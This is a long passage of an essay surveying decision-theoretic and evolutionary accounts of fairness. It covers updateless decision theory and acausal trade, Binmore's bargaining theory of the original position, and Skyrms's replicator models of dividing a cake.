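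Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, and he corrected it the following year. The flaw shows up in a game where an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently after the other result. An agent that expects to pick $10 after one result has reason to pick $10 after the other too. This is a coordination problem, like two drivers settling on a side of the road, except that the same agent makes both choices. Choosing a single policy for both results at once gets the agent $20.

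An "updateless" agent still uses evidence, because a good policy often makes the agent's act depend on what it sees. Dai gives the example of an agent that must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. The best policy is to say ½ for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, as ordinary probability theory advises. The mugging is unusual because what you would do after tails affects what you get after heads.

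*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a policy can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent can't always imitate the best policy. Choosing a policy therefore never does worse and sometimes does better. The argument is sound if we judge the results from the position of the earlier self, who doesn't know how the coin will land. But after tails, the person who refused has $100 more than the person who paid, and she may ask why the heads case should matter to her now. A defender can reply that she would have wanted it to matter, which brings back Dai's test of whether an agent would rewrite itself.

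*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game with the same structure but no strange being who hands out money. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks, so if she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob has to say ½ each time and she loses 25 cents. Keeping to that policy means hiding a low card even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

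This reasoning is of some use to anyone who bluffs, keeps confidences or refuses on principle to answer a certain kind of question. But *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Alice can do this because she has only two cards to consider, but nobody can list everything that might happen in a life.

### The rich person and the poor person

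The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the Omega case to charity in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which was published on April Fools' Day and builds, half in jest, to an argument for the existence of God. In it, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor person says that before God decided, he resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other if and only if he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. He turned out poor, and the question is whether the rich person will give him money anyway.

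Someone who pays Omega has a similar reason to say yes, because giving follows a policy that would have brought her help if the positions had been reversed. Alexander thinks this gets us most of the way to Rawls's veil of ignorance, and from there to morality. He also mentions two complications that the argument passes over. The poor person may not really be able to predict the rich one's thoughts, and may not really have made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

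Both complications are serious. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and can predict, but a beggar can claim any past resolution and has every incentive to claim a generous one. To see how much prediction matters, suppose, using the foragers' numbers, that each person had an even chance of getting 16 units or nothing, that they will never meet again, and that the other person would have given to her if and only if he predicted that she would give to him. A policy of giving 1 unit is worth having if his predictions are right more than about 56% of the time. The threshold rises to about 63% for giving 4 units and 71% for giving half. So poor predictors might still support small gifts among strangers, while an equal split would need people who know each other fairly well.

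The argument also needs a *shared prior*. The rich person must think that her earlier self had a good chance of ending up poor, and the poor person must think that his had a good chance of ending up rich, or they will not agree on what they would have promised. Each must also have had an earlier self who could have become either of them. In Alexander's story, God's decision supplies this. In ordinary life, two fishermen who set out on the same morning can point to a time when this was true of them, but a duke and his gardener would have trouble finding one.

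Where these conditions hold, the result extends the insurance argument to two parties who will never meet again. The foragers shared because they would meet again, but here the rich one gives because of what would have happened if things had turned out differently.

### The golden rule as a trade

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has generalised this into what he calls *counterfactual trade*. Decision theorists already use the term *acausal trade* for an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, where each helps the other because it predicts that the other will do likewise. Such predictions are very hard to make about unknown strangers, but Cotton-Barratt suggests that it is easy to think about one kind of stranger, the person in front of you as they would be if your positions were reversed. That person can just as easily imagine the actual case. The two of you would agree on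 roughly the rule that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you.

Trading with someone who exists only in the imagination sounds odd, as readers told Cotton-Barratt. He has two answers. Anyone who believes in a very large universe may think that the reversed case is real somewhere and care about the people in it. Alternatively, the imaginary trade may be a convenient rule of thumb that leads people to help each other in real life. People who say of a friend "I know they would have done the same for me" seem to reason this way. The friend is real, and if they really would have done the same, they may yet have the chance. The second answer is more believable, though it relies on the ordinary benefits of having good friends.

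The account predicts that people will feel weaker obligations as social distance grows, because it is easier to imagine trading places with a neighbour than with someone from a distant society, and easier to trust that the neighbour imagines it too. People do seem to feel this way, but that is only mild support, because kinship, affection and the chance of meeting again also fade with distance. A better test would make trading places more vivid without changing the chance of meeting again. Cotton-Barratt thinks something like this is possible, since social changes can alter which reversals come to mind, but he did not work it out. He also claims only that the golden rule could have originated in trade.

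The AI researcher Andrew Critch considers general norms instead of individual trades. He proposes asking which norms most reasoning beings would endorse when they reflect on what other such beings would endorse, an approach he calls "acausal normalcy". His main candidates concern boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes. This approach requires less prediction than individual trades do, because nobody has to model a particular partner. But Critch's choice of norms is largely conjecture, and he doesn't expect humans or AI systems to follow them automatically.

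### Partners who differ

Cotton-Barratt's account has trouble with cases where it's unclear what reversing the positions would mean. One reader raised the case of a white slaveowner in the United States in the early nineteenth century. The institutions that made one man an owner and the other his slave were not neutral between them, and a world where they had swapped places would have needed a different history and perhaps different people. Cotton-Barratt replied that the trade doesn't need an exact reversal, and that the owner could consider any case in which the other man had power over him. He conceded that such cases come to mind less readily, so people would trade less across them. The theory therefore protects people least where one group has dominated another for so long that nobody can picture the reverse.

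A related problem is that my giving is no sign that you would have given unless we reason alike. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, considers the proposal that agents should compromise with everyone in the universe who makes decisions in a similar way. He suspects that an agent's decisions are much more strongly correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If he is right, the argument supports cooperation mostly among people who already want the same things.

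*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to objections, argues that updateless choice, which means choosing as one would have before learning one's position, makes many interactions more symmetric. A rich person and a poor person who face different decisions today faced the same one before either knew their position. This works well for differences that luck produced after the two had started out alike. It helps less with differences that were there from the start, such as a forager's known skill at hunting, and it cannot make people with different values, such as a miser and a philanthropist, reason alike.

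### Whose prior?

Two people who reason identically can still reach different policies if they start from different probabilities. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated this with No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you might meet either one, the best policy depends on which is more likely. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Another commenter answered that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared. That is sensible advice, but someone who drops No-mega from her prior because Omega has appeared has begun to update, and she needs a reason not to drop the heads case too.

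Updateless decision theory requires a person to choose policies using his prior, but human beings have no official prior, and the theory does not specify how far back to go. Suppose the founders of the village drew lots for the good valley and the bare rock, and the valley has passed from parent to child ever since. If the heir judges policies by the odds on the day of the draw, sharing looks good to him. If he judges them by the odds on the day before his own birth, his parents already own the valley, and sharing looks like only a loss.

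The difficulty grows when both parties are updateless. Suppose each side in a bargain can insist or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one insists, she gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. An agent whose prior gives the other a more than 50% chance of yielding expects to do best by committing to insist. If both agents do this, they get nothing, although either would have yielded and got 1 if she had let herself respond to the other's commitment. Soto compares this to a clash between different notions of fairness and has found no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would converge on compatible ones.

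Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's picture of agents who are afraid to learn. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, because learning is just reacting to news in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the problem remained, because the past self still has to decide which future acts should depend on which news, and different priors give different answers. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on what they work out by reasoning but not on what they observe. That would at least remove the incentive to commit early and think later, but Soto doubted that every agent would accept the restriction.

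The dispute over priors matters little where the odds are public. Two fishermen who have watched the same weather for twenty years have nearly the same prior about tomorrow's catch. The dispute becomes serious when someone tries to extend the argument from fishing to inherited wealth.

### Power and concern for others

Tamsin Leake, who works on the theory of rational agents, disagrees in *Tamsin Leake's Shortform* with people who think that they want things only for themselves but that decision theory makes them altruistic. Leake argues that such cooperation is proportional to the other party's power and lasts only as long as it is useful. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* supports the first point, stating that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

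Alexander's essay contains a possible answer. It describes superintelligent machines that merge their goals, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Alexander suggests that the machines might decide to count the weak for more than their strength would earn, so that they would do better if they had turned out weak themselves. This would help a poor person whom the rich could imagine having been, but not a cow, because a cow can't adopt a policy on how it would treat farmers if the positions were reversed.

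Leake considered a similar reply and granted that it may be correct as strategy. It can be wise to promote everyone's happiness because it would be bad if agents like oneself did not. But that reason still concerns one's own prospects, and a person who cares about others wants them to be happy whatever the strategic situation. This is persuasive about motives, but it does not rule out the historical claim that strategic benefits produced those motives. Parental love may have spread because loved children were more likely to survive, yet parents don't love their children in order to spread anything. Similarly, selection could have favoured people who simply enjoy sharing, because sharers did better ex ante, and those people would now meet Leake's standard for caring about others.

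### An earlier self who never existed

The last objection is that nobody was ever ignorant of who they were. Before Omega's coin landed, an actual person had an even chance of being asked for $100, but the heir to the good valley never had an earlier self who didn't know who they would be.

The fact that someone would have agreed to share if he had been ignorant of the facts doesn't by itself oblige him to share. People would have agreed to all sorts of things in circumstances that never arose. If a millionaire had offered you a fortune yesterday to give away your shoes today, you would have accepted, but nobody made the offer, so you have no reason to give them away. Some principle has to separate the hypothetical agreements that bind from the ones that don't.

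Updateless decision theory scores a policy by what depends on it in the cases that the prior takes seriously. Omega made the $10,000 depend on what you would do, whereas no fortune ever depended on your shoes. That dependence is what makes paying worthwhile, so it doesn't matter that you had no chance to promise anything. *Another attempt to explain UDT* states the underlying idea that, until you learn which of several situations you are in, you may act as though you were in all of them, as all your copies at once.

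For the heir, that reply works only if the man on the bare rock is in some sense one of his copies, or if his prior includes a case where he was born on the rock himself and a richer neighbour helped him because of the policy he follows now. He may be willing to think of himself that way, but neither his interests nor the mathematics of choosing policies requires it.

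## From one's own possible futures to other people's positions

The heir to the good valley has nothing to gain from imagining that he was born on the bare rock. Yet people understand at once how to imagine such a thing when asked, and many feel that the answer matters. Binmore thinks evolution can explain this. In his view, an animal that can plan for its own good and bad days already has most of what it needs to judge from behind a veil of ignorance, and our ancestors acquired the rest in a few small steps.

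### Insurance without contracts

A vampire bat is likely to die if it goes more than about sixty hours without blood, and on some nights it finds none. A hungry bat begs from its roostmates, which sometimes regurgitate part of their own meal for it. In 1984 the biologist Wilkinson reported that bats feed unrelated roostmates as well as relatives, and are much more likely to feed those that have fed them before. Binmore regards this as mutual insurance. No outside authority enforces it, but a bat that refuses to share may get no help when it finds no blood itself.

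Binmore gives human food sharing the same origin. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (2001), he quotes the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard's remark that "it is scarcity and not sufficiency that makes people generous". One objection is that early humans were not clever enough to work out the terms of an insurance policy. Binmore answers that a motorcyclist solves a very hard control problem without being a mathematician. A habit of sharing can likewise survive because it works, even if nobody who has it knows why.

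Two foragers who settle their terms behind a veil of uncertainty each value a pact as

½ U(me, lucky) + ½ U(me, unlucky).

This takes some imagination, since a well-fed person has to picture herself hungry. But both people in the sum are possible versions of herself, and by evening she will be one of them.

### From relatives to strangers

Binmore thinks food sharing began within families, where animals already had a reason to give weight to others. According to Hamilton's rule, a principle of evolutionary biology, natural selection favours animals that care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. A full sibling counts for half as much as oneself and a full cousin for an eighth, because an eighth is the probability that a cousin shares a newly mutated gene. Adam, deciding whether to feed his cousin Eve, would therefore act as if he were maximising

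U(Adam) + ⅛ U(Eve).

If the square roots in the forager example measured fitness, a lucky forager who followed this rule and expected nothing in return would give a full sibling 3.2 of the 16 units, but a cousin only about a quarter of a unit. Kinship can start the sharing, but the sharing doesn't extend far beyond the immediate family unless the giver can expect something back.

Binmore's decisive step is to combine the two sums. The chooser keeps the form of the insurance pact but replaces one of her own possible future selves with a person in another body, whom she considers much as she would a sister or a cousin. The sum becomes

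½ U(Adam) + ½ U(Eve),

which is the impartial observer's calculation. Binmore argues that this is a smaller change than it seems. People want different things when they are tired and hungry than when they are comfortable, so in a sense a forager who plans for a bad day is already planning for somebody else.

That is more persuasive as psychology than as biology. Adam's hungry future self has all of Adam's genes, so selection favours taking full account of him. This reason does not apply to strangers, and a forager who fed strangers as readily as he provided for his own future would, other things being equal, leave fewer descendants.

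Binmore suggests that people first extended the habit to strangers by mistake. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an expanding circle, where the circle is the set of people to whom a moral rule applies. Someone who has always lived among relatives may treat a newcomer who marries into the clan as a relative too, because they have no other model to follow. Most such mistakes are harmful, and selection removes them. But if the newcomer responds in kind and both do better, the mistaken behaviour is an equilibrium of the wider game and can last. This account doesn't require a complete sense of fairness to have appeared in a single mutation. Binmore presents it as a guess, and it shows only that such a history is possible.

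### Comparing Adam with Eve

Anyone who includes another person's utility in the sum has to compare it with her own. Binmore relies on empathy for this, which he distinguishes from sympathy. Someone who sympathises with Eve adopts Eve's preferences, whereas someone who empathises works out how things look to Eve but keeps her own preferences. She can then form an *empathetic preference* between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* repeats Binmore's example, in which Eve is modest, while Adam likes apples and doesn't mind being naked. Someone who knows this might say that she would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple, whatever she thinks of apples or nakedness.

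Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, consistent preferences of this kind amount to a rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Binmore expresses the rate with two positive numbers, the *social indices* w_A and w_E, and only their ratio matters. Harsanyi had hoped that psychological laws common to all humans would fix the rate, but Binmore thinks culture does. He thinks people within a family base it on how closely they are related. When a clan adopted a stranger, its members had to decide how close a relative to count him as, and different clans could decide differently. People now pick up their society's indices without reflection, by imitating those they admire.

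He compares the result to language. On this view, all human languages share a deep structure, but a child learns Japanese in Japan and French in France. Similarly, he thinks everyone inherits the procedure of the original position and learns locally how much each person's gains count.

### Choosing among workable deals

Foragers who meet every day can sustain many different sharing deals without police, so they need some way to settle on one. Binmore holds that our foraging ancestors had no leaders to choose for them, and that fairness evolved to do this job. His modern examples are small matters, such as who goes through a door first, who takes a parking space, and whose turn it is to wash the dishes. People mostly settle these without noticing that there was a problem to solve.

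In his theory, which deal is fair depends on whether anyone can enforce it. Ślepowroński reproduces an example in which Adam and Eve choose among ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows their gains over that outcome at the three places that matter.

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
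| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

Suppose Adam and Eve have equal social indices, and each pretends to have an even chance of turning out to be either one. The average gain is 26 at place 8 and 24 at place 6, so they agree on place 8. If a government or strong peer pressure will enforce the agreement, place 8 is the outcome. This is Harsanyi's utilitarian result, the one with the largest total gain.

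Without enforcement, whoever turns out to be Eve has a complaint. She has gained 16, whereas a fresh draw would be worth 26 to her. As Sugden noted in his comment on Binmore's lecture, the theory gives anyone who dislikes the result the right to demand that the whole exercise be run again. At place 6 the two gains are equal, so nobody wants another draw. The outcome is egalitarian in Binmore's special sense, which Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, writes as

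(x_A − s_A) / w_A = (x_E − s_E) / w_E.

Here x is a person's utility under the deal and s is their utility without it. The utilitarian rule instead maximises x_A/w_A + x_E/w_E. A large social index therefore helps its holder under the egalitarian rule but hurts them under the utilitarian one. Binmore finds support for the egalitarian rule in psychologists' experiments on fairness. These experiments led the psychologists to propose that people divide a surplus in proportion to each person's perceived worth, which is the same equation as the egalitarian rule.

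The case for equal gains depends heavily on the right to a new draw, and the real Eve has no lottery to re-enter. If she refuses to meet Adam at place 8, she gets 2 instead of 18, so in a repeated game both of them could keep to place 8 without police. A lack of enforcement rules out deals that leave somebody worse off than having no deal, but it singles out equal gains only if people already treat the imaginary draw as one they are entitled to repeat.

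### When one forager is better than the other

The two foragers in the earlier example had equal odds, which hides most of the differences between these rules. When odds and appetites are equal, hard bargaining, equal gains and impartial judgement all give each forager 8 units.

Suppose instead that one forager is more skilled and finds the 16 units on 80% of days, while the other finds them on the remaining 20%. Alone, the skilled forager averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the other averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An equal split would give the skilled forager only 2.83, so she refuses it even before she knows the day's luck. To do as well as she does alone, she needs 10.24 units every day (the square of 3.2), while the other needs only 0.64. Both therefore gain from any deal that gives the skilled forager between 10.24 and 15.36 units every day and the other the rest.

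Economists often predict the outcome of such a negotiation with the *Nash bargain*, the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Under ideal conditions, two rational people with equal bargaining power who negotiate face to face, with no appeal to fairness, should settle there. If the skilled forager gets a units, the product is

(√a − 3.2) × (√(16 − a) − 0.8),

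and it is largest when a is about 13.1. The *equal-gains* deal is Binmore's egalitarian rule with equal social indices. It sets the two brackets equal, which happens at about 14.1 units.

| Arrangement | Food, skilled and other | Utility, skilled and other | Gain over going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 14.1 and 1.9 | 3.76 and 1.36 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| Nash bargain | 13.1 and 2.9 | 3.62 and 1.70 | 0.42 and 0.90 |
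| Impartial observer | 8 and 8 | 2.83 and 2.83 | −0.37 and 2.03 |

The Nash bargain gives the weaker forager more food than the equal-gains deal does. At the equal-gains split of 14.1 and 1.9 units, she has so little food that moving slightly more to her raises her gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the skilled forager's. At the Nash bargain, the two percentages are equal. The Nash bargain also doesn't require comparing the two foragers' utilities. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles the product of the gains for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. The same doubling would change both the equal-gains deal and the observer's choice.

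Neither bargain comes close to 8 and 8. The skilled forager doesn't know whether tomorrow will be one of her bad days, but she knows that she is skilled, and she bargains accordingly. Real uncertainty is about luck, while people behind the veil of ignorance also don't know their talents or the circumstances of their birth. These two kinds of uncertainty lead to different terms as soon as the foragers' odds are unequal. Once one forager succeeds on more than about 71% of days, an equal split is worse for her than no deal. In the extreme case, the heir to the good valley never has a bad day, so no deal would benefit him.

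Binmore's version of the original position is closer to insurance than to the impartial observer. It measures each party's gains from what they would have without a deal, so the skilled forager's talent still counts in her favour. The observer's division would leave her 0.37 worse off than she would be on her own, so somebody would have to force her to accept it.

Binmore also argues that, in a settled context, cultural evolution will change how people value one another, and with it their social indices, until the egalitarian deal coincides with the Nash bargain. For the two foragers, the weaker one's index would have to be about 2.13 times the skilled one's, the ratio of 0.90 to 0.42. The theory makes a similar prediction about status. As Le Pargneux (2025) summarises it in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, high status raises what a person has without a deal but lowers their index, so they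 start further ahead and gain less from the agreement.

With those indices, the weighted utilitarian sum is also largest at 13.1 and 2.9. So once culture has adapted, a fairness norm of either kind gives the skilled forager the same amount she would have got by bargaining hard, and only saves the two of them the trouble of arguing.

Fairness changes the outcome only while circumstances change faster than the indices. Suppose the weaker forager improves until the two have even odds. A new bargain would give each of them 8 units. The egalitarian rule with the old indices would give 9.7 units to the improved forager and 6.3 to her partner, until people learned to value the two alike. So the theory predicts that people's sense of fairness will sometimes reflect a balance of power that no longer exists.

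### Does anyone imagine a bargain?

Sugden doubts that people need any of this apparatus. He imagines waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car. Binmore's theory seems to require him to reconstruct a bargain in the original position, using his own comparison of the two drivers' utilities and his guess at the other driver's comparison. In his experience, whoever reaches the junction first goes first, and when there are queues on both roads the drivers take turns. He thinks this rule spread because it is easy to learn and to apply to new situations. In Sugden's view, Binmore looks at morality as a game theorist would and tries to convince his audience that evolution has selected a theory about ideally rational agents.

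Binmore replied that a Nash equilibrium describes both what rational players would do and where an evolutionary process stops, so a theorist can use rational bargainers to predict the result of a process in which nobody reasons. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) adds that the outcome need only be *as if* people had bargained behind the veil. He agrees with Sugden that norms usually develop slowly through culture, but they disagree about whether fairness norms are special among conventions. Binmore accepts that his method is speculative.

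The as-if reply answers the objection about overburdened drivers, but it leaves the theory with less evidence. If people can follow fairness norms without imagining anything, then the norms are no evidence that the ability to imagine being someone else grew out of bargaining over one's own future. Support for the theory then has to come from how well actual norms match the bargains it predicts.

This suggests a way to tell the two accounts apart. A first-come rule takes no account of which driver is in the greater hurry, whereas people who might turn out to be either driver would want the one who loses more by waiting to go first. Binmore predicts that fairness norms in all well-established societies respond in the same way to need, ability, effort and status. The crossroads example seems to support Sugden, although a defender of Binmore could say that drivers would agree on a simple rule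 because they can't see who is in a hurry. Customs for sharing food are a better test, because hunger is easier to observe.

### What use is a sense of justice?

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, questions how a moral sense could have evolved among the selfish foragers in Binmore's story. If they watched one another closely enough to catch every cheat, they would have been in constant contact and could simply have bargained, each using whatever strength he had. Anyone who held back to consider how things looked from behind a veil would have done worse than a rival who didn't.

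If instead they often lost sight of one another, someone who came across honey in the forest could eat some and hide the rest. A shared sense of justice might then have helped settle the terms of cooperation, but thoroughly selfish people would have broken those terms so often that many forms of cooperation would have failed. Seabright also considers a middle case, in which people watch one another enough to punish cheats but have too little contact to bargain. He finds it implausible because a group can agree on its rules at an occasional meeting, while enforcement needs constant attention, including to whether others are doing their share of the punishing.

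Binmore answers that the sense of fairness evolved before language had developed far enough for anyone to negotiate, and that people now rely on it mainly when negotiating is impossible or not worth the time. As for cheating, he thinks people in small groups watch one another with almost no effort. He says his own neighbours in a small village enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings.

The point about language answers the first half of the dilemma well. But it makes Binmore depend even more on the as-if reading, since creatures that couldn't yet negotiate can hardly have rehearsed negotiations in their heads. The point about villages is weaker. Neighbours may notice a visitor, but they don't see what a forager eats alone in the forest, and Binmore himself describes people in foraging societies secretly hoarding food when they think they can get away with it. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral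 ethics meets natural justice*, attacks the same part of the theory on mathematical grounds, arguing that the cooperative equilibria of repeated games lack dynamic stability when there are several players.

Seabright's own solution is that humans evolved a real disposition to return kindness and punish cheating, even when they don't benefit from doing so. A person with this disposition can be an attractive partner, because others can trust her even when she would gain by cheating. He derives a simple theory of justice from this disposition. If you fed me when I was hungry, the useful time to return the favor is when you are hungry, and to judge that I have to put myself in your position and imagine what you want. He thus arrives at empathy without using any kind of veil.

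Seabright and Binmore are closer than their exchange suggests. Seabright thinks a few people with this disposition may be enough, because selfish people will imitate them to win trust. Binmore describes a model job market, with eight employers and nine workers, that works in much this way. One player in eight automatically offers good wages or hard work until somebody breaks the pattern. The others are selfish, but in one equilibrium they behave the same way until the last rounds. Binmore thinks his automatic cooperators have unusually strong everyday habits, not a special gene.

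### From washing the dishes to reforming society

Binmore would like people to use the original position for large political questions as well as small domestic ones, though he doesn't claim that morality requires this. He describes the original position as a tool that people happen to have evolved, and he thinks it might help them agree on reforms because they already know how to use it.

In a December 2025 article, Ślepowroński accepts Binmore's history for the sake of argument and contends that it undermines this hope. Binmore often warns that norms misfire outside the setting they evolved for. He says many inexperienced laboratory subjects cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once because they are following habits that suit the repeated games of ordinary life. By the same reasoning, people's feelings about fairness may be a poor guide to a national system of taxes and pensions,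 which is very different from a band of foragers.

Ślepowroński's other main objection is that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with the alternatives. Prices coordinate millions of strangers who never have to compare their utilities, and laws and chains of command also work on a larger scale than fairness norms ever have. Binmore says that fairness evolved for cases where no dominant leader was available, so he hardly thinks it is the only way to coordinate. But a reformer would need a reason to believe that fairness does better than markets or governments at the tasks they now perform, and the theory doesn't provide one.

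Drawing on the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, Ślepowroński raises a further problem about power. Binmore's social indices bring back the influence of status, which Rawls designed the original position to remove. Binmore accepts this. He thinks people will not agree, on grounds of fairness, to a reform whose results seem unfair by their existing customs. In his view, a campaign against slavery in the ancient world would have been pointless, because even Aristotle believed that nature had made barbarians slaves. He may be right about tactics, but his view also means that the master's advantages would be part of the starting point, and a "fair" deal could only add something to what the slave already had.

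Ślepowroński suggests keeping fairness norms for the local matters they suit, such as rules for a shared pasture, and leaving larger tasks to markets, courts and public authorities. He recognises that a local sense of fairness can entrench something like a caste system, so he wants higher authorities to guarantee basic rights and the freedom to leave. Binmore's theory gives no independent standard for choosing those guarantees. Binmore holds that nobody has any moral authority to appeal to, and that people change their society's rules when enough of them want to and are close enough to power to do it.

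## Evolutionary models of fair division

Binmore describes the history of fairness as a slow process in which some habits spread and others die out, but he mostly reasons about where such a process would end. Other theorists simulate the process by starting with a population whose members divide things in different ways, letting the more successful ways multiply, and seeing which remain. These models can show which conditions equal shares depend on, and whether uncertainty about one's own position is among them, but they cannot establish how people actually came to share.

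### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined two strangers who each write down how much of a cake they want. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Neither moves first, so this game has no strong or weak role, unlike the ultimatum game.

Skyrms's simplest version allows demands of a third, a half or two-thirds. Suppose that fractions m, f and g of the population make these modest, fair and greedy demands, and that people meet at random. A modest demand always fits, a fair one fits unless the other person is greedy, and a greedy one fits only with a modest one. The average payoffs are therefore

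π(modest) = 1/3,

π(fair) = ½ (m + f),

π(greedy) = ⅔ m.

The *replicator equation* turns these payoffs into evolution. If x is the share of the population making some demand, its share in the next generation is

x′ = x · π / π̄,

where π is that demand's average payoff and π̄ is the average for the whole population. Demands that do better than average spread. Biologists devised the equation for asexual reproduction, but it also describes people who imitate others in proportion to their success, as Alexander and Skyrms (1999) note in *Bargaining with Neighbors*.

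A population in which everyone demands half is stable. Each member gets 1/2, while a lone newcomer who demanded 1/3 would get only 1/3, and one who demanded more than half would get nothing. No other single demand is stable when everyone makes it.

A population can be stable if half the people are modest and demand ⅓ of the cake, while the other half are greedy and demand ⅔. The modest people always get ⅓, and the greedy ones get ⅔ half the time, which also averages ⅓. A lone person who demanded ½ would get it only half the time, for an average of ¼, and would die out. This stable population still wastes a third of its cake on average, because two greedy people who meet get nothing and two modest people leave a third unclaimed.

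The outcome depends on the population's starting mix. Demanding half beats demanding a third as long as fewer than a third of the people are greedy. The population is at a tipping point when half are modest, a sixth are fair and a third are greedy, and everyone averages 1/3. From there, a few extra fair-dealers lead the population to equal division, and a few extra greedy people lead it to the wasteful mixture.

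Alexander and Skyrms ran a version with ten dimes 100,000 times, each time from a random starting mix of demands.

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 dimes | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

Between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division, depending on how finely the money was divided. Equal division is therefore the most likely result, though not inevitable, if every starting mix of demands is equally probable, but nobody knows what mix early humans began with.

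Demanding half succeeds because it is the only demand that uses up the cake exactly when both people make it. A greedy demand does well while it is rare, but as it spreads, the people who make it meet each other more often and get nothing. The result doesn't depend on insurance, because the payoffs are amounts of cake and a person with an even chance of either share would value every agreed split equally. The game doesn't have two distinct sides, so nobody can settle permanently on the better one. This is a weak form of role swapping, and in about two runs out of five it isn't enough to produce equal division.

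### When like meets like

Skyrms found that the wasteful mixture virtually disappears if people are somewhat more likely than chance to meet others who make the same demand. He wrote the probability that a person making demand S meets another such person as

p(S) + e · (1 − p(S)),

where p(S) is the share of the population demanding S and e measures how strongly like meets like. Suppose e is 0.2. Greedy people now run into each other too often, so the mixture shifts until 62.5% are modest and both types again average 1/3. A rare fair-dealer meets another fair-dealer 20% of the time and a modest person 50% of the time. She averages ½ × 0.7 = 0.35, which is more than 1/3, so fair-dealing spreads. The same calculation works for any e above 1/6.

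D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why people should tend to meet others who make the same demand. Relatives may resemble each other, but Skyrms gives no evidence that people inherit a tendency to demand half, and he wants his account to cover cultural change too. If people choose their demands sensibly, someone surrounded by people who demand little should demand a lot rather than imitate them.

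The three types also have different incentives to seek out their own kind. Fair-dealers gain from finding each other, modest people do equally well with anyone, and greedy people gain from avoiding each other. In simulations where only the fair-dealers sorted themselves, with e at 0.2, the wasteful mixture reappeared. A rare fair-dealer in that mixture would average about 0.3. When greedy people avoided each other to the same degree, the range of starting points leading to the mixture grew by about 67%. Lowering both groups' payoffs for being selective enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

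A year later, Alexander and Skyrms described a population in which players tend to meet others with the same strategy without seeking them out. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player divides ten dimes with eight neighbours, then copies the most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, in about 16 generations on average. It failed only when fewer than 17 players started by demanding five dimes.

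Fair dealing spreads from the edge of a patch of fair-dealers. A player just outside the patch who demands six has, at best, five neighbours who demand four. She earns 30 dimes from them and nothing from the three fair-dealers she faces. A fair-dealer facing her earns 35 dimes, 25 from the five fair-dealers around him and 10 from two players across the border who demand four. The players along the border therefore copy the fair-dealers, and the patch grows. When Alexander and Skyrms gave each player eight new random neighbours every generation, equal division won only 68% to 70% of the time, so its greater success in the original model depends mostly on players keeping the same neighbours.

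This is a good answer for villagers who learn from the people they deal with and can't easily deal with anyone else. It doesn't help if a greedy person can walk to the next valley and find modest partners there. Tennant (1999), in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, also objects that the picture is very different when one considers the genetic bases of the three dispositions. This objection matters much less if people learn fair-dealing than if it is inborn.

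### Memory and mistakes

Random experimentation could also move a population out of the wasteful mixture. Suppose that, of 10,000 people, two-thirds demand four dimes and one-third demand six. Demanding five beats demanding four only when fewer than a fifth of the population demands six, so at least 1,334 of those demanding six would have to try five at the same time. If people occasionally experiment at random, this will happen eventually. A chance return to the mixture takes far longer, so in the very long run the population spends almost all its time at equal division. Alexander and Skyrms were not satisfied with this explanation because it "lives at infinity", meaning that it depends on what happens in the very long run.

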